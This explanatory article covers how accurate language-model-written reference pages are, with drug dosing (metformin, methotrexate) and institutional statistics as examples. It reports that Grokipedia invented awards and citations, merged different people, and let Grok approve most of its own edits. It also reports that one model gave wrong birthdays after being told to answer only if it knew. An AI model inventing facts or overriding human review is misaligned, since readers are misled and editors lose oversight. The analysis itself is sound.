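# Publishing Reference Text Written by Language Models: Accuracy of Drug Information and Institutional Statistics

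## What generated reference pages are and which facts they carry

A reference page is a published text that readers consult for facts, such as an encyclopedia entry, a medicine leaflet or a university profile. Companies and institutions now fill such pages with text from language models, the software behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The largest collection, the encyclopedia Grokipedia, has more than six million entries. Small errors in much of this content do little harm, but they matter more in drug information and figures about institutions, where one wrong digit or missing condition can make a sentence false without making it less readable.

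### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token may be a whole word or a fragment. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come from training, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* divides into two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of existing text, including its errors and outdated statements, up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. In fine-tuning, they adjust it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. A model working this way continues the text plausibly without ever looking up a fact. On well-covered subjects, the plausible continuation is usually true.

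Generated reference text is often wrong on small details. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, apart from two correction terms that are small for facts of this kind. The classifier does well on spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern to use for birthdays, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the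 capitals of countries wrong, because these appear so often in the training text. A small college's enrolment in a given year, or the maximum dose of a little-used drug for a child, is probably more like a birthday than a capital.

Later training could teach a model to leave a gap where it lacks the fact. But most of the tests on which developers compete give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes a smaller test of DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025. The team asked the model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told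 it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Larger models have absorbed far more facts, but they cannot always produce them on demand. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it inside its original passage, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to produce 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not produce directly. They did much worse on obscure facts than on popular ones. These models are older than those of late 2026, so the failure rates may have fallen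 since. The test was also easier in one respect, because it included only facts that do not change over time, whereas doses and enrolment figures do.

### Memory, retrieval and database fields

Everything so far concerns models writing from memory, without a source document. The usual alternative is retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how software first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. It then searches the index for each request and gives the model the best matches along with the request. In newer systems the model decides whether to search, for what, and how often. A publisher can update the collection without retraining anything, and a checker can compare each sentence with a passage, whereas text written from memory has no retrieved passage to check against, even when it is right. However,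 the paper notes that splitting documents at a fixed length can break them in mid-thought. The model could then receive a dose without the line that says which patients it is for.

When a value comes from a database field, the model does not generate it. In the sentence "The university enrolled ___ students in autumn 2025", software copies the number from a record into the blank, and the model writes at most the words around it. One page can combine all three methods, with a history section written from memory, a research summary written from retrieved documents, and a box of figures filled from a database.

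### Grokipedia and other generated pages

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, with 885,279 entries from its chatbot Grok. In Musk's account, quoted by Tuquero (2025) in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, Grok went through the top million Wikipedia articles, researched the rest of the public internet, and was to "add, modify and delete". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all the entries within days of the launch. About 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and others copied Wikipedia without a notice. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". The entries at launch matched about 12% of English Wikipedia's articles, but those articles drew roughly 69% of its page views.

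Grokipedia grew quickly and unevenly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia 'Is Growing' After Surging to 1.8M Articles* gives 1,795,736 entries on 30 December 2025, and EDMO, a European observatory of online disinformation, put the total at more than six million by mid-January. That is roughly a quarter of a million new entries a day, too many for any editorial staff to have read. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok had also come to submit more than three quarters of the suggested edits, and that it decided whether to accept each one. Wikipedia bars generated submissions, and people there both suggest edits and decide on them.

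Grokipedia is the best-studied case, but other generated pages reach readers in less visible ways. Search engines place generated summaries above their links, including for health questions. A pharmacy or health publisher can use a model to turn a medicine's official document into a plain-language leaflet. University directories, ranking sites and country guides often need thousands of institutional profiles in the same format, which makes it tempting to generate them.

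### What a drug entry contains

The example below uses metformin, a common diabetes drug, to show the parts of a drug entry. The values come from the US label for ordinary (immediate-release) tablets of Glucophage, a brand of metformin.

| Part | Metformin, US label | Section of US label | Section of EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication: a condition the medicine has approval to treat | Type 2 diabetes, alongside diet and exercise, in adults and in children from 10 years | 1 | 4.1 |
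| Dose instruction | Adults start with 500 mg by mouth twice a day or 850 mg once a day, with meals; at most 2,550 mg a day, in divided doses | 2 | 4.2 |
| Contraindication: a condition that rules the medicine out | Severe kidney impairment (a filtration rate, eGFR, below 30), among others | 4 | 4.3 |
| Interaction: an effect of another substance on the treatment | Alcohol raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 7 | 4.5 |
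| Side-effect frequency | Diarrhoea in 53% of trial patients on the drug, 12% on placebo | 6 | 4.8 |

A complete dose instruction must include the amount, form, route, interval, maximum and patient group. The 2,550 mg maximum applies to adults on ordinary tablets. For children, and for adults on the extended-release version, the maximum is 2,000 mg. An entry that gives only "up to 2,550 mg a day" is incorrect, even though the number was copied correctly, because it omits the form and patient group.

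In the United States, the authoritative document on a drug is its label, also called the prescribing information, which the Food and Drug Administration approves. The European Union's counterpart is the summary of product characteristics. Both are written for doctors and pharmacists. The patient leaflet in an EU medicine box is derived from the summary. It puts the same content into everyday language, and EU law requires it to agree with the summary. A writer who finds the leaflet vague should go back to the summary.

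The US and EU documents can differ without either being wrong, so a drug entry has to name the country and product it describes. The EU summary for metformin allows adults up to 3,000 mg a day. It also sorts side effects into fixed frequency bands, from "very common" (at least 1 patient in 10) and "common" (at least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10) down to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Someone who reads "common" in its ordinary sense will picture a much higher risk than the regulator meant. These documents state what a regulator has approved, which is narrower than medical practice, since doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for uses outside its label.

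### What makes an institutional statistic complete

A figure about an organisation or country needs five details: the entity it covers, the definition of what is counted, the unit, the period and the data release. "The university has 20,000 students" gives none of these in usable form. Readers can't tell whether the figure covers one campus or the whole state system, whether it includes exchange and distance learners, or whether it counts people or full-time equivalents, in which two half-time students make one. The sentence also omits the period, such as the autumn term of 2025, and the data release, which is the dated edition of the dataset that supplied the number. The release is needed because statistical offices revise their figures.

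Article counts for encyclopedias show how easily a figure can be separated from its scope or date. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, gives Wikipedia 68 million articles. Grokipedia's entry on Wikipedia, in the week of Grokipedia's launch, gave more than 7 million. Both figures are sound, because Adair counted every language edition and the entry counted only English. Further down, the same entry put the English total at "over 6.8 million" for the same month, October 2025. But Wikipedia's count had already passed 6.9 million in January 2025, according to Michigan Public's *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other* (2025). The most likely explanation is that the entry gave an older count with a newer date.

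Grokipedia's audience figures have a similar problem. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the site's own counter shows over 83 million views of its Barack Obama entry, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimates 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June 2026. At that monthly rate, the whole site would not have had 83 million visits since its launch. Perhaps the counter includes automated requests, or traffic was once much higher. Without a definition of "view", nobody should publish the larger number as a count of readers.

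### Why a published page differs from a chat answer

A chatbot can make every mistake that a reference page can, but its answer goes to one person, who can object. Joseph Reagle, a communication scholar at Northeastern University, told Tuquero that AI is useful when it is interactive and accepts pushback. Readers can't interact with a reference page or push back on it. A chatbot could ask about a person's age and kidney function before discussing metformin, but a page has to state every condition because healthy adults and patients with failing kidneys read the same text. An error on the page reaches all of them until someone corrects it.

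Errors in generated reference pages can remain in copies after the pages are corrected. A March 2026 analysis by the search-data firm Ahrefs, cited by DiResta and Robertson, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, so Grokipedia's share is still small. But when an AI system repeats a figure, it usually leaves out the surrounding text that might have made a reader suspicious, and the publisher of the original page can't recall the copy.

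Permanence also has an advantage, because a publisher can check a page once, before release, on behalf of every later reader. Nobody can check a chat answer in advance, because it does not exist until someone asks for it.

### Four kinds of error

An editor checks a page by dividing it into claims, each a single statement such as one dose or one enrolment figure, and comparing each with evidence. The evidence may confirm the claim (supported), conflict with it (contradicted) or fail to settle it (unverifiable). The third verdict is easy to neglect. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist said that her father died in May 2021, but Tuquero traced the citation to a magazine's 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. The claim may be true, but an article from 2017 can't confirm or refute a death in 2021. Claims can be wrong in four main ways.

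An invention is a detail that the model produced with no basis in any source. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia had credited him with an award from Manhattan College that he never won. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage describes an entry about himself that cited an article he never wrote and a published reply to it that did not exist either. The basic facts of his biography were accurate, and the inventions clustered in political content, such as the section headed "Controversies and Criticism". Savage blames an instruction to find conservative criticism, but the model might also have invented details because it had too little real material to put under a heading. Invention is the best-known kind of error but not necessarily the most frequent. Only seven of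 the 32 errors that Adair counted in his entry were inventions.

A change of meaning is a difference in medical content that someone introduces by rewording, shortening or simplifying a text. For example, a leaflet might replace metformin's contraindication in severe kidney impairment with "not recommended for people with kidney problems". This softens a prohibition into advice and extends it to many patients who are allowed to take the drug. Because the new wording sounds reasonable, a reader without the label would not notice the change.

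An entity mix-up attaches facts about one person, drug or institution to another with the same or a similar name. Grokipedia's second article on Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, listed an earlier career in which he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox. That career belonged to Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. Miami University, in Ohio, and the University of Miami, in Florida, are easy to confuse in the same way, as are the allergy drug hydroxyzine and the blood-pressure drug hydralazine. A careless check can miss these errors because each misplaced fact has a real source.

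Stale text was correct when written, but its source has since changed. Grokipedia stopped processing edits in late April 2026 and resumed about five months later. Silverman (2026), in *Briefing*, reported a test by his co-author Alexios Mantzarlis, who checked the entries for ten countries that had changed leaders during the pause. Eight named the wrong head of government; the United Kingdom's still named Keir Starmer, whom Andy Burnham had replaced in July. Because Mantzarlis chose countries where the answer had changed, eight in ten is not an estimate of the error rate for country pages in general. The SpaceX entry was only partly stale. It reported the company's June 2026 stock market flotation near the top but treated it as a future event further down.

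## Choosing how the text is produced: from memory, from sources or from a database

The kinds of errors on a page depend largely on where its facts come from. A model writing from memory can invent an enrolment figure. Taking the figure from a database prevents this, but the figure can still be a year out of date. A publisher therefore determines much of a page's accuracy before any writing starts, by choosing a source for each fact.

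### One fact by three routes

For example, a publisher can ask a model to write a profile of a small college from memory, including its enrolment. This takes a single step and costs a fraction of a cent. However, the publisher has no way of knowing which year the enrolment figure describes, and cannot tell from the page whether it is out of date, invented or another college's.

Retrieval takes more preparation. The publisher decides whether the software may search the open web or only a closed collection, such as the college's annual reports. The software finds passages about the college, and the model writes from them and cites them. The publisher pays for the searches and for all the text the model reads. The model is less likely to invent facts, but the search may return a page about a similarly named college or a report from five years ago. The model may also fill a gap in the passages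 from memory, and the finished sentence won't show which parts it filled in.

To fill a field from a database, a publisher must first build or license a table with a row for each college and a column for each statistic. The publisher also needs a rule for matching each page to its row and another for handling missing values. Most of the expense comes before the first page, and each additional page adds almost nothing. The figures on the page will match the record, but they will mislead readers if the rule picks the wrong row or the record is out of date. An error in the rule affects every page, but correcting it once fixes them all.

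### LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), the largest test of writing from memory, consists of about 1.3 million articles that three models wrote without source documents between January and March 2026. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million of them, and two models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 120,000 each.

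Each model started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It proposed section headings, wrote the article under them and marked as links the names that might deserve articles of their own. The software then discarded generic terms such as "engineer", merged duplicates such as Germany and Deutschland, and queued the rest. Only about 1.5% of gpt-5-mini's 70 million links remained. The merging could itself cause entity mix-ups, which is a problem for reference pages. For example, it combined two places that the model called simply "Dresden" into one subject.

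The whole project cost about $3,500 in OpenAI fees, including the tests. Judging from the price Saeed and Razniewski give for one optional step, writing the articles with gpt-5-mini seems to have cost around $2,600 per million, or about a quarter of a cent each.

To measure accuracy, a second model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article. Each claim had to name the subject and state a single fact. Software then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's text could not influence which evidence was used to check it. The evidence was either the subject's Wikipedia article or, in a separate test, up to three pages from vetted sites such as Britannica, government agencies and scientific journals. Based on this evidence, the same model labelled each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its instructions stressed that a claim is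 not contradicted just because the evidence doesn't mention it.

Suppose an article yields N claims, of which S are supported, C contradicted and U unverifiable. The four measures are:

- precision = S / (S + C)
- true rate = S / N
- false rate = C / N
- unverifiable rate = U / N

The last three add up to 100%. Precision leaves out unverifiable claims, so it can be high even when most claims are unverifiable. For example, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims in the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, contradicted none and neither supported nor contradicted the other six. The article therefore had a precision of 100% and a true rate of 40%. Saeed and Razniewski calculated each measure for each article, then averaged the results across articles.

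In a random sample of 1,000 articles by gpt-5-mini, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. In the articles on those subjects, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. A second sample grouped articles by how many links they were from the starting point. Subjects further away tend to be more obscure, and Wikipedia covered all ten sampled subjects at one link but only about half at six.

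| Links from Vannevar Bush | Articles judged | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The 94% at the top comes from only ten articles, so the fall from 85% to 56%, which is still steep, is safer to quote. Nearly all of the change is from true to unverifiable, and the false rate hardly changes. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample that Wikipedia doesn't cover, 311 had usable evidence on the vetted sites, and the true rate for those was 57.6%.

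### Extra reasoning and fact sheets

Saeed and Razniewski also tried to improve the writing by raising gpt-5-mini's reasoning setting from "minimal" to "low", which lets the model work through more intermediate text before it answers. Precision fell by one to four points in all four versions of this test. With the settings they used for the full encyclopedia, it fell from 94.7% to 90.7%, and the false rate rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. They think the longer reasoning added speculative detail.

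This seems to conflict with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. The results may differ because a quiz question fixes what the model must recall, while a model writing an article chooses how much to state and may make more claims when it reasons for longer. The test also compared only two low reasoning settings of one small model, so it is weak evidence about what a late-2026 model would do with a long time to think.

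It worked better to have the model first list facts in which it was at least 75% confident and then write the article. Precision rose from 94.7% to 96.2%, and the unverifiable rate fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. Saeed and Razniewski left this step out of the full run because it would have added about $850 per million articles, which a publisher of medicine pages would surely pay.

With the same model and settings, the false rate was 4.5% on the 500 test articles but 1.2% on the random sample. Obscurity can't easily explain the gap, since the false rate was also low close to the starting point. The measured rate may depend a good deal on which articles are tested and how the judge sees the evidence, so a publisher should not plan around 1.2%.

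### How far to trust the LLMpedia figures

An unverifiable claim may still be true. When the judge checked the computational linguistics article against the vetted sites, it found support for five of the article's six unverifiable claims. In the random sample, about 99% of claims would be correct if all the unverifiable ones were true, and 68% if they were all false. The original paper leans towards the higher figure and attributes the shortfall to coverage rather than hallucination. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a follow-up in September, is more careful and accepts that the evidence isn't enough to tell little-known truths from plausible inventions. The argument by Kalai and colleagues about rare facts gives some reason for pessimism, because the facts that Wikipedia omits are often the ones that rarely appear in training text. The distinction matters less to a publisher, who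 shouldn't print an unconfirmed dose in either case.

Saeed and Razniewski stress that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam. But the two scores measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other. Every MMLU question has a right answer, which the model sees among the options. An article can contain claims that no available document settles, and the 68.4% figure counts those claims as failures. On the claims that Wikipedia did settle, gpt-5-mini's precision was 97.1%, which is above its MMLU score.

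The judge is a bigger concern, because it was a small, cheap model and one person checked only 129 of its verdicts by hand. On the 99 that used Wikipedia, the checker agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "contradicted" ones and 94% of the "unverifiable" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out. That is true of their sample, which contained 33 verdicts of each kind, but in the encyclopedia supported claims outnumber contradicted ones by more than fifty to one, so mistakes among the "supported" verdicts affect the overall rates far more. If the checker's disagreements held for the whole encyclopedia, the true supported rate would be nearer 62% than 68%. The checker rejected four of the 33 "supported" verdicts. If even one of those four was a real contradiction, the same share across the encyclopedia would add about two percentage points to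 the false rate of 1.2%.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Agreement on 82% of the 33 "contradicted" verdicts means the checker gave that verdict to at least 27 claims, but its reported total for that verdict, over all 99 claims, is only 24.

Nobody measured what the articles left out. The method tests only what the text asserts, so an entry on metformin could omit severe kidney impairment and still score 100%. Ten claims are also a small sample of an article of nearly 900 words, and the public audit covers only 2,010 of 1.3 million subjects. The follow-up paper warns that some subjects may not exist, and it describes LLMpedia as a research tool, not a reference encyclopedia.

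Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a cheap model can write about well-known subjects from memory with few errors that a quick check against Wikipedia would catch. It also shows that writing from memory isn't good enough for less well-known subjects. Most small colleges and many drugs are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

### What goes into Grokipedia

xAI has not published its method for Grokipedia, so researchers have had to work it out from the pages. The notice of adaptation from Wikipedia that appeared on 56% of the launch entries turns out to mark a real difference. Triedman and Mantzarlis split the entries into passages and scored how close each passage was in meaning to its nearest match on Wikipedia. Entries with the notice averaged 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the rest averaged 0.77.

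The system had more freedom to choose sources in the entries without the notice. About 11.7% of these entries cite at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Across all entries, sources that those editors call "generally unreliable" make up 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.9% on Wikipedia. These ratings cover only 880 sites, so most citations on both encyclopedias have no rating, and Wikipedia's own preferences shaped the list. The 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok itself are harder to explain away. For example, a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites a chat in which a user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on him.

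A larger share of prominent pages seems to be rewritten. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, PNAS, 2026) compared 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions from November 2025, using a score that combined eight measures of similarity. The pairs fell into two groups, in which about 34% were close copies and 66% had diverged. In the diverged group, Grokipedia's articles averaged about 9,000 words to Wikipedia's 6,900, and had 21 references per 1,000 words to Wikipedia's 35. A standard readability formula placed these Grokipedia articles at the level of a university graduate and the Wikipedia versions near the end of secondary school. The news outlets cited by these Grokipedia articles were, on average, somewhat further to the right than Wikipedia's, though still left-leaning overall.

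The two studies differ on how much Grokipedia copies because they looked at different pages. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that xAI's system was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes among editors, and the most-edited articles have many of both. Popularity alone had the opposite effect, as heavily viewed pages were more likely to stay unchanged.

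The newest comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), uses pages from September 2026 and classifies nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. It reports that recent versions of Grokipedia appear to rely less on Wikipedia's text. The share of citations that go to academic work is about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia, while the share that go to posts by private individuals is nearly five times as large in Grokipedia. On science, technology and medicine, companies' publications about their own business supply 19% of Grokipedia's citations and 11% of Wikipedia's. Relying on such sources would be a problem on a drug page, because a press release is no substitute for the drug's label.

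Mehdizadeh and colleagues also found that Grokipedia adds references at a nearly constant rate, about 21 per 1,000 words, while Wikipedia's rate varies widely. This may be because the system spreads citations evenly, whereas human editors add them where someone has challenged a claim. A long reference list on a generated page may therefore be a poor guide to how well the page's riskiest sentences are supported.

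### Why similar wording does not guarantee accuracy

These comparisons describe wording and sources. To compare accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski chose 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia articles that also had Grokipedia entries. They had gpt-5-mini write an article on each subject from memory and judged both versions in the same way.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
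| False, against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable, against Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True, against vetted sites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False, against vetted sites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Overlap with Wikipedia's distinctive vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Grokipedia did worse even when checked against Wikipedia, although its wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. The test should have favoured it, because any sentence it had copied faithfully would have counted as supported.

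The advantage of writing from memory is probably smaller than it looks. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so ten claims from one are more likely to include minor details that Wikipedia never mentions. Length could account for many of the extra unverifiable claims, but it explains the doubled rate of false claims less well. The subjects are also among the best documented in the world, which helps a model writing without sources, so the same result is unlikely for a regional college.

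The finding about wording is more robust, because similarity scores are averages over a whole text. If someone changed metformin's daily maximum from 2,550 mg to 2,250 mg in an article of several thousand words, the score would barely move. A perfect copy keeps the original's mistakes and doesn't receive later corrections. A system that rewrites can add errors when it draws on several pages. Saeed and Razniewski found a Grokipedia entry that blended three men called Martin Schmidt, and another that merged a politician with a basketball player. Each passage in a blended biography may match a real source almost word for word. A third entry included the model's instructions to its search tools in the published text, which suggests that the system was retrieving documents as it wrote.

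Low similarity is not evidence of error either. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David replaced Wikipedia's single long sentence of film titles with a readable summary and a table, and Triedman and Mantzarlis judged that an improvement.

### Tests of writing with retrieval

Grokipedia is only one retrieval system, and its design is undisclosed, so it can't represent the method as a whole. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven other retrieval systems, all "deep research" agents that search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. The agents wrote articles on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia pages date from March 2025 or later and have passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. Most of the models could not have seen those pages in training, and the agents had instructions not to read them.

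The best agents wrote well, according to a judge model that compared each article with Wikipedia's on 39 points of style, neutrality and breadth. It preferred the version by Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, on 58% of the points, and the version by an open-source agent running on GPT-5 on 54%. The judge agreed with human annotators about 84% of the time, but it was also a Google model, which may have helped Google's agent.

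The agents' weak point was factual coverage. On average, even the best agent's articles contained only about 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia versions. In an article about parasitic ants, every agent covered the general definitions but missed precise quantities such as gene counts. This measure is somewhat harsh, because two good human writers would also choose different facts, and the scoring excluded statements that cited the forbidden Wikipedia page. But a reference page about an institution consists largely of precise quantities, so similar omissions could leave out much of what it needs.

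For the two best writers, the cited web page supported about 67% of statements. Most of the other statements were not wrong. Across the agents with usable citations, only 3% to 7% of statements contradicted their own source, and some of the unsupported ones were due to paywalls or misplaced citations. The 67% is not comparable to LLMpedia's 68%, which measures support from Wikipedia on an easier set of subjects, so the similar figures don't show that retrieval gains nothing.

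An agent can also follow its sources and still be wrong. The same open-source agent, running on the older GPT-4.1, had the lowest rate of contradictions with its own citations, about 3%, and the highest rate with Wikipedia, about 25%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had taken in incorrect information from the web. This is the best argument for a publisher to use a closed collection of chosen documents. Retrieval also costs more than writing from memory. A hundred articles cost $157 with Google's agent and $461 with the GPT-5 one, roughly 600 and 1,800 times as much as with gpt-5-mini, though still only a few dollars per article.

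The agents date from December 2025, and today's models would probably do better. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), published in October, tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, Gemma 4, a small model, improved from 34.7% to about 49%, while GPT-5.4 went from 63.2% to about 64%. Stronger models seem to need documents less for settled science, but even a strong model needs a source for the number of students who enrolled after its training ended. Retrieval also provides a passage to check the answer against, a benefit these scores don't measure.

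The favourable results tend to come from better sources. *From Papers to Mechanisms* (October 2026) combined web search with a knowledge base of scientific mechanisms that had been verified in a separate step. The combination scored 60.1% for correctness, on average 3.7 points more than whichever source did better alone. Open search has the advantage of range. Adair, who found many errors in Grokipedia's articles about him, also credits it with finding details from obscure parts of the internet. An editor could similarly use an agent to find leads, then confirm them elsewhere.

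### Filling values from a database

Generating text from a database predates language models and doesn't require one. e_mln_e (2026) describes how Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia Foundation project, uses functions written by volunteers to turn entries in the structured database Wikidata into sentences. *Leveraging Grammatical Framework and WordNet for Natural Language Generation from Wikidata* (Angelov and Carrion del Fresno, 2025) describes a prototype that uses grammar rules to produce basic articles in 26 languages. The paper presents the output as a baseline that people can quickly edit to publishable quality. Text generated this way tends to be plain and repetitive, and it can include only what the database contains.

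A language model can write the prose while software fills in the values. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses this method to produce artificial German hospital letters. The prompt forbids the model to write any name, date, address or number from the patient's details. Instead, the model writes a placeholder from a fixed catalogue and adds the grammatical case so that the name will fit the German sentence. A separate program then replaces every placeholder with the real value. The prompt also forbids new placeholders, so where the catalogue has none for a report number, the model must omit the number or write a general phrase such as "see report".

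The same design would suit a university profile. Software could fill in the enrolment figure and its term from the same record, so the two would always match. The words around them would still need checking. If the model writes that enrolment "rose to" the inserted figure, it makes a claim about the previous year that doesn't come from the database. A publisher can forbid such comparisons or have software calculate them too.

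### Matching facts to routes

Most pages should use more than one of these methods. The best method for each fact depends on how often the fact changes, whether a reliable table already contains it, and how much harm a small error would do.

| Fact | Suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, staff numbers, population | Database field | Official tables hold the value together with its period and definition |
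| Dose instruction | Database field if the record holds the whole instruction, otherwise retrieval from the drug label | A field with only the amount would lose the form, route or patient group |
| Indications and contraindications | Retrieval from the drug label | The conditions take full sentences to state, and their wording matters |
| A college's history, mergers and research | Retrieval from chosen documents | No table holds these, and readers need a citation |
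| General explanations, such as what a clinical trial is | Memory, with an editor's review | Training text repeats them constantly, and they change slowly |

When a page mixes routes, it is hard to tell from the model's fluent prose which route each fact came from. The publisher's software should therefore record, for each sentence, whether its facts came from a field, a retrieved passage or the model's memory. An editor can then spend the least time on numbers the software copied and the most on specific claims with no source. It also helps to decide in advance what happens when a route fails. If a college has no current enrolment record, for example, the software should drop the sentence, because a model will usually fill the gap with a plausible but unsupported number.

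## Getting drug indications, doses and formulations right

As the metformin example showed, a dose can be wrong even when the milligram amount is right. A mistake in how often to take a drug can do as much harm as a mistake in the amount.

### Methotrexate, a drug with six doses

Methotrexate treats some cancers and, mostly at lower doses, arthritis and psoriasis. The current US label from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, dates from May 2026 and gives separate dosing for each of six indications. Doses in mg/m² depend on the patient's body surface area, which doctors estimate from height and weight.

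| Indication | Patients | Dose by mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia | Adults and children | Start at 20 mg/m² once a week, with other drugs |
| Mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin | Adults | 25 to 75 mg once a week alone, or 10 mg/m² twice a week with other drugs |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma that has returned or resisted treatment | Adults | 2.5 mg two to four times a week, at most 10 mg a week, with other drugs |
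| Rheumatoid arthritis | Adults | Start at 7.5 mg once a week; more serious side effects above 20 mg |
| Polyarticular juvenile idiopathic arthritis | Children | Start at 10 mg/m² once a week; more serious side effects above 30 mg/m² |
| Severe psoriasis | Adults | 10 to 25 mg once a week, at most 30 mg a week |

An adult with rheumatoid arthritis starts methotrexate at 7.5 mg, or three 2.5 mg tablets, once a week. If a page gives the dose as daily instead of weekly, a reader who follows it will take 52.5 mg a week. That is seven times the intended dose, and serious side effects become more likely above 20 mg a week. The label's boxed warning lists deaths from accidental daily use. A language model may be prone to this error because people take most tablets every day and "once daily" is a likely phrase after a dose.

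A usable record for this dose would name the product and country, the indication, the patient group, the amount, the tablet strength, the route, the interval and the upper limit. It would also mark 7.5 mg as a starting dose and give the date of the label. For psoriasis the label sets a firm maximum, but for rheumatoid arthritis it gives only a level above which the risk rises. If the publisher's template requires a maximum, a model or a hurried editor will probably enter 20 mg for rheumatoid arthritis, presenting a caution as a firm limit. The template should therefore accept "none stated".

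### Which automatic checks would catch "daily"

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Adults with rheumatoid arthritis start with 7.5 mg of methotrexate by mouth once daily." It would pass several plausible checks, even though methotrexate is taken once weekly for this condition.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drug name appears in the label | Passes | The name is right |
| Every number appears in the label | Passes | 7.5 mg is the correct amount |
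| The phrase "once daily" appears in the label | Passes | It occurs in the boxed warning about deaths |
| The single dose is below the limit for arthritis | Passes | 7.5 mg is below 20 mg |
| The weekly total is below the highest weekly dose in the label | Passes | 52.5 mg is below the 75 mg for mycosis fungoides |
| The weekly total is below the limit for arthritis | Catches it | 52.5 mg is above 20 mg |
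| The interval matches the interval in the record | Catches it | "Daily" differs from "weekly" |

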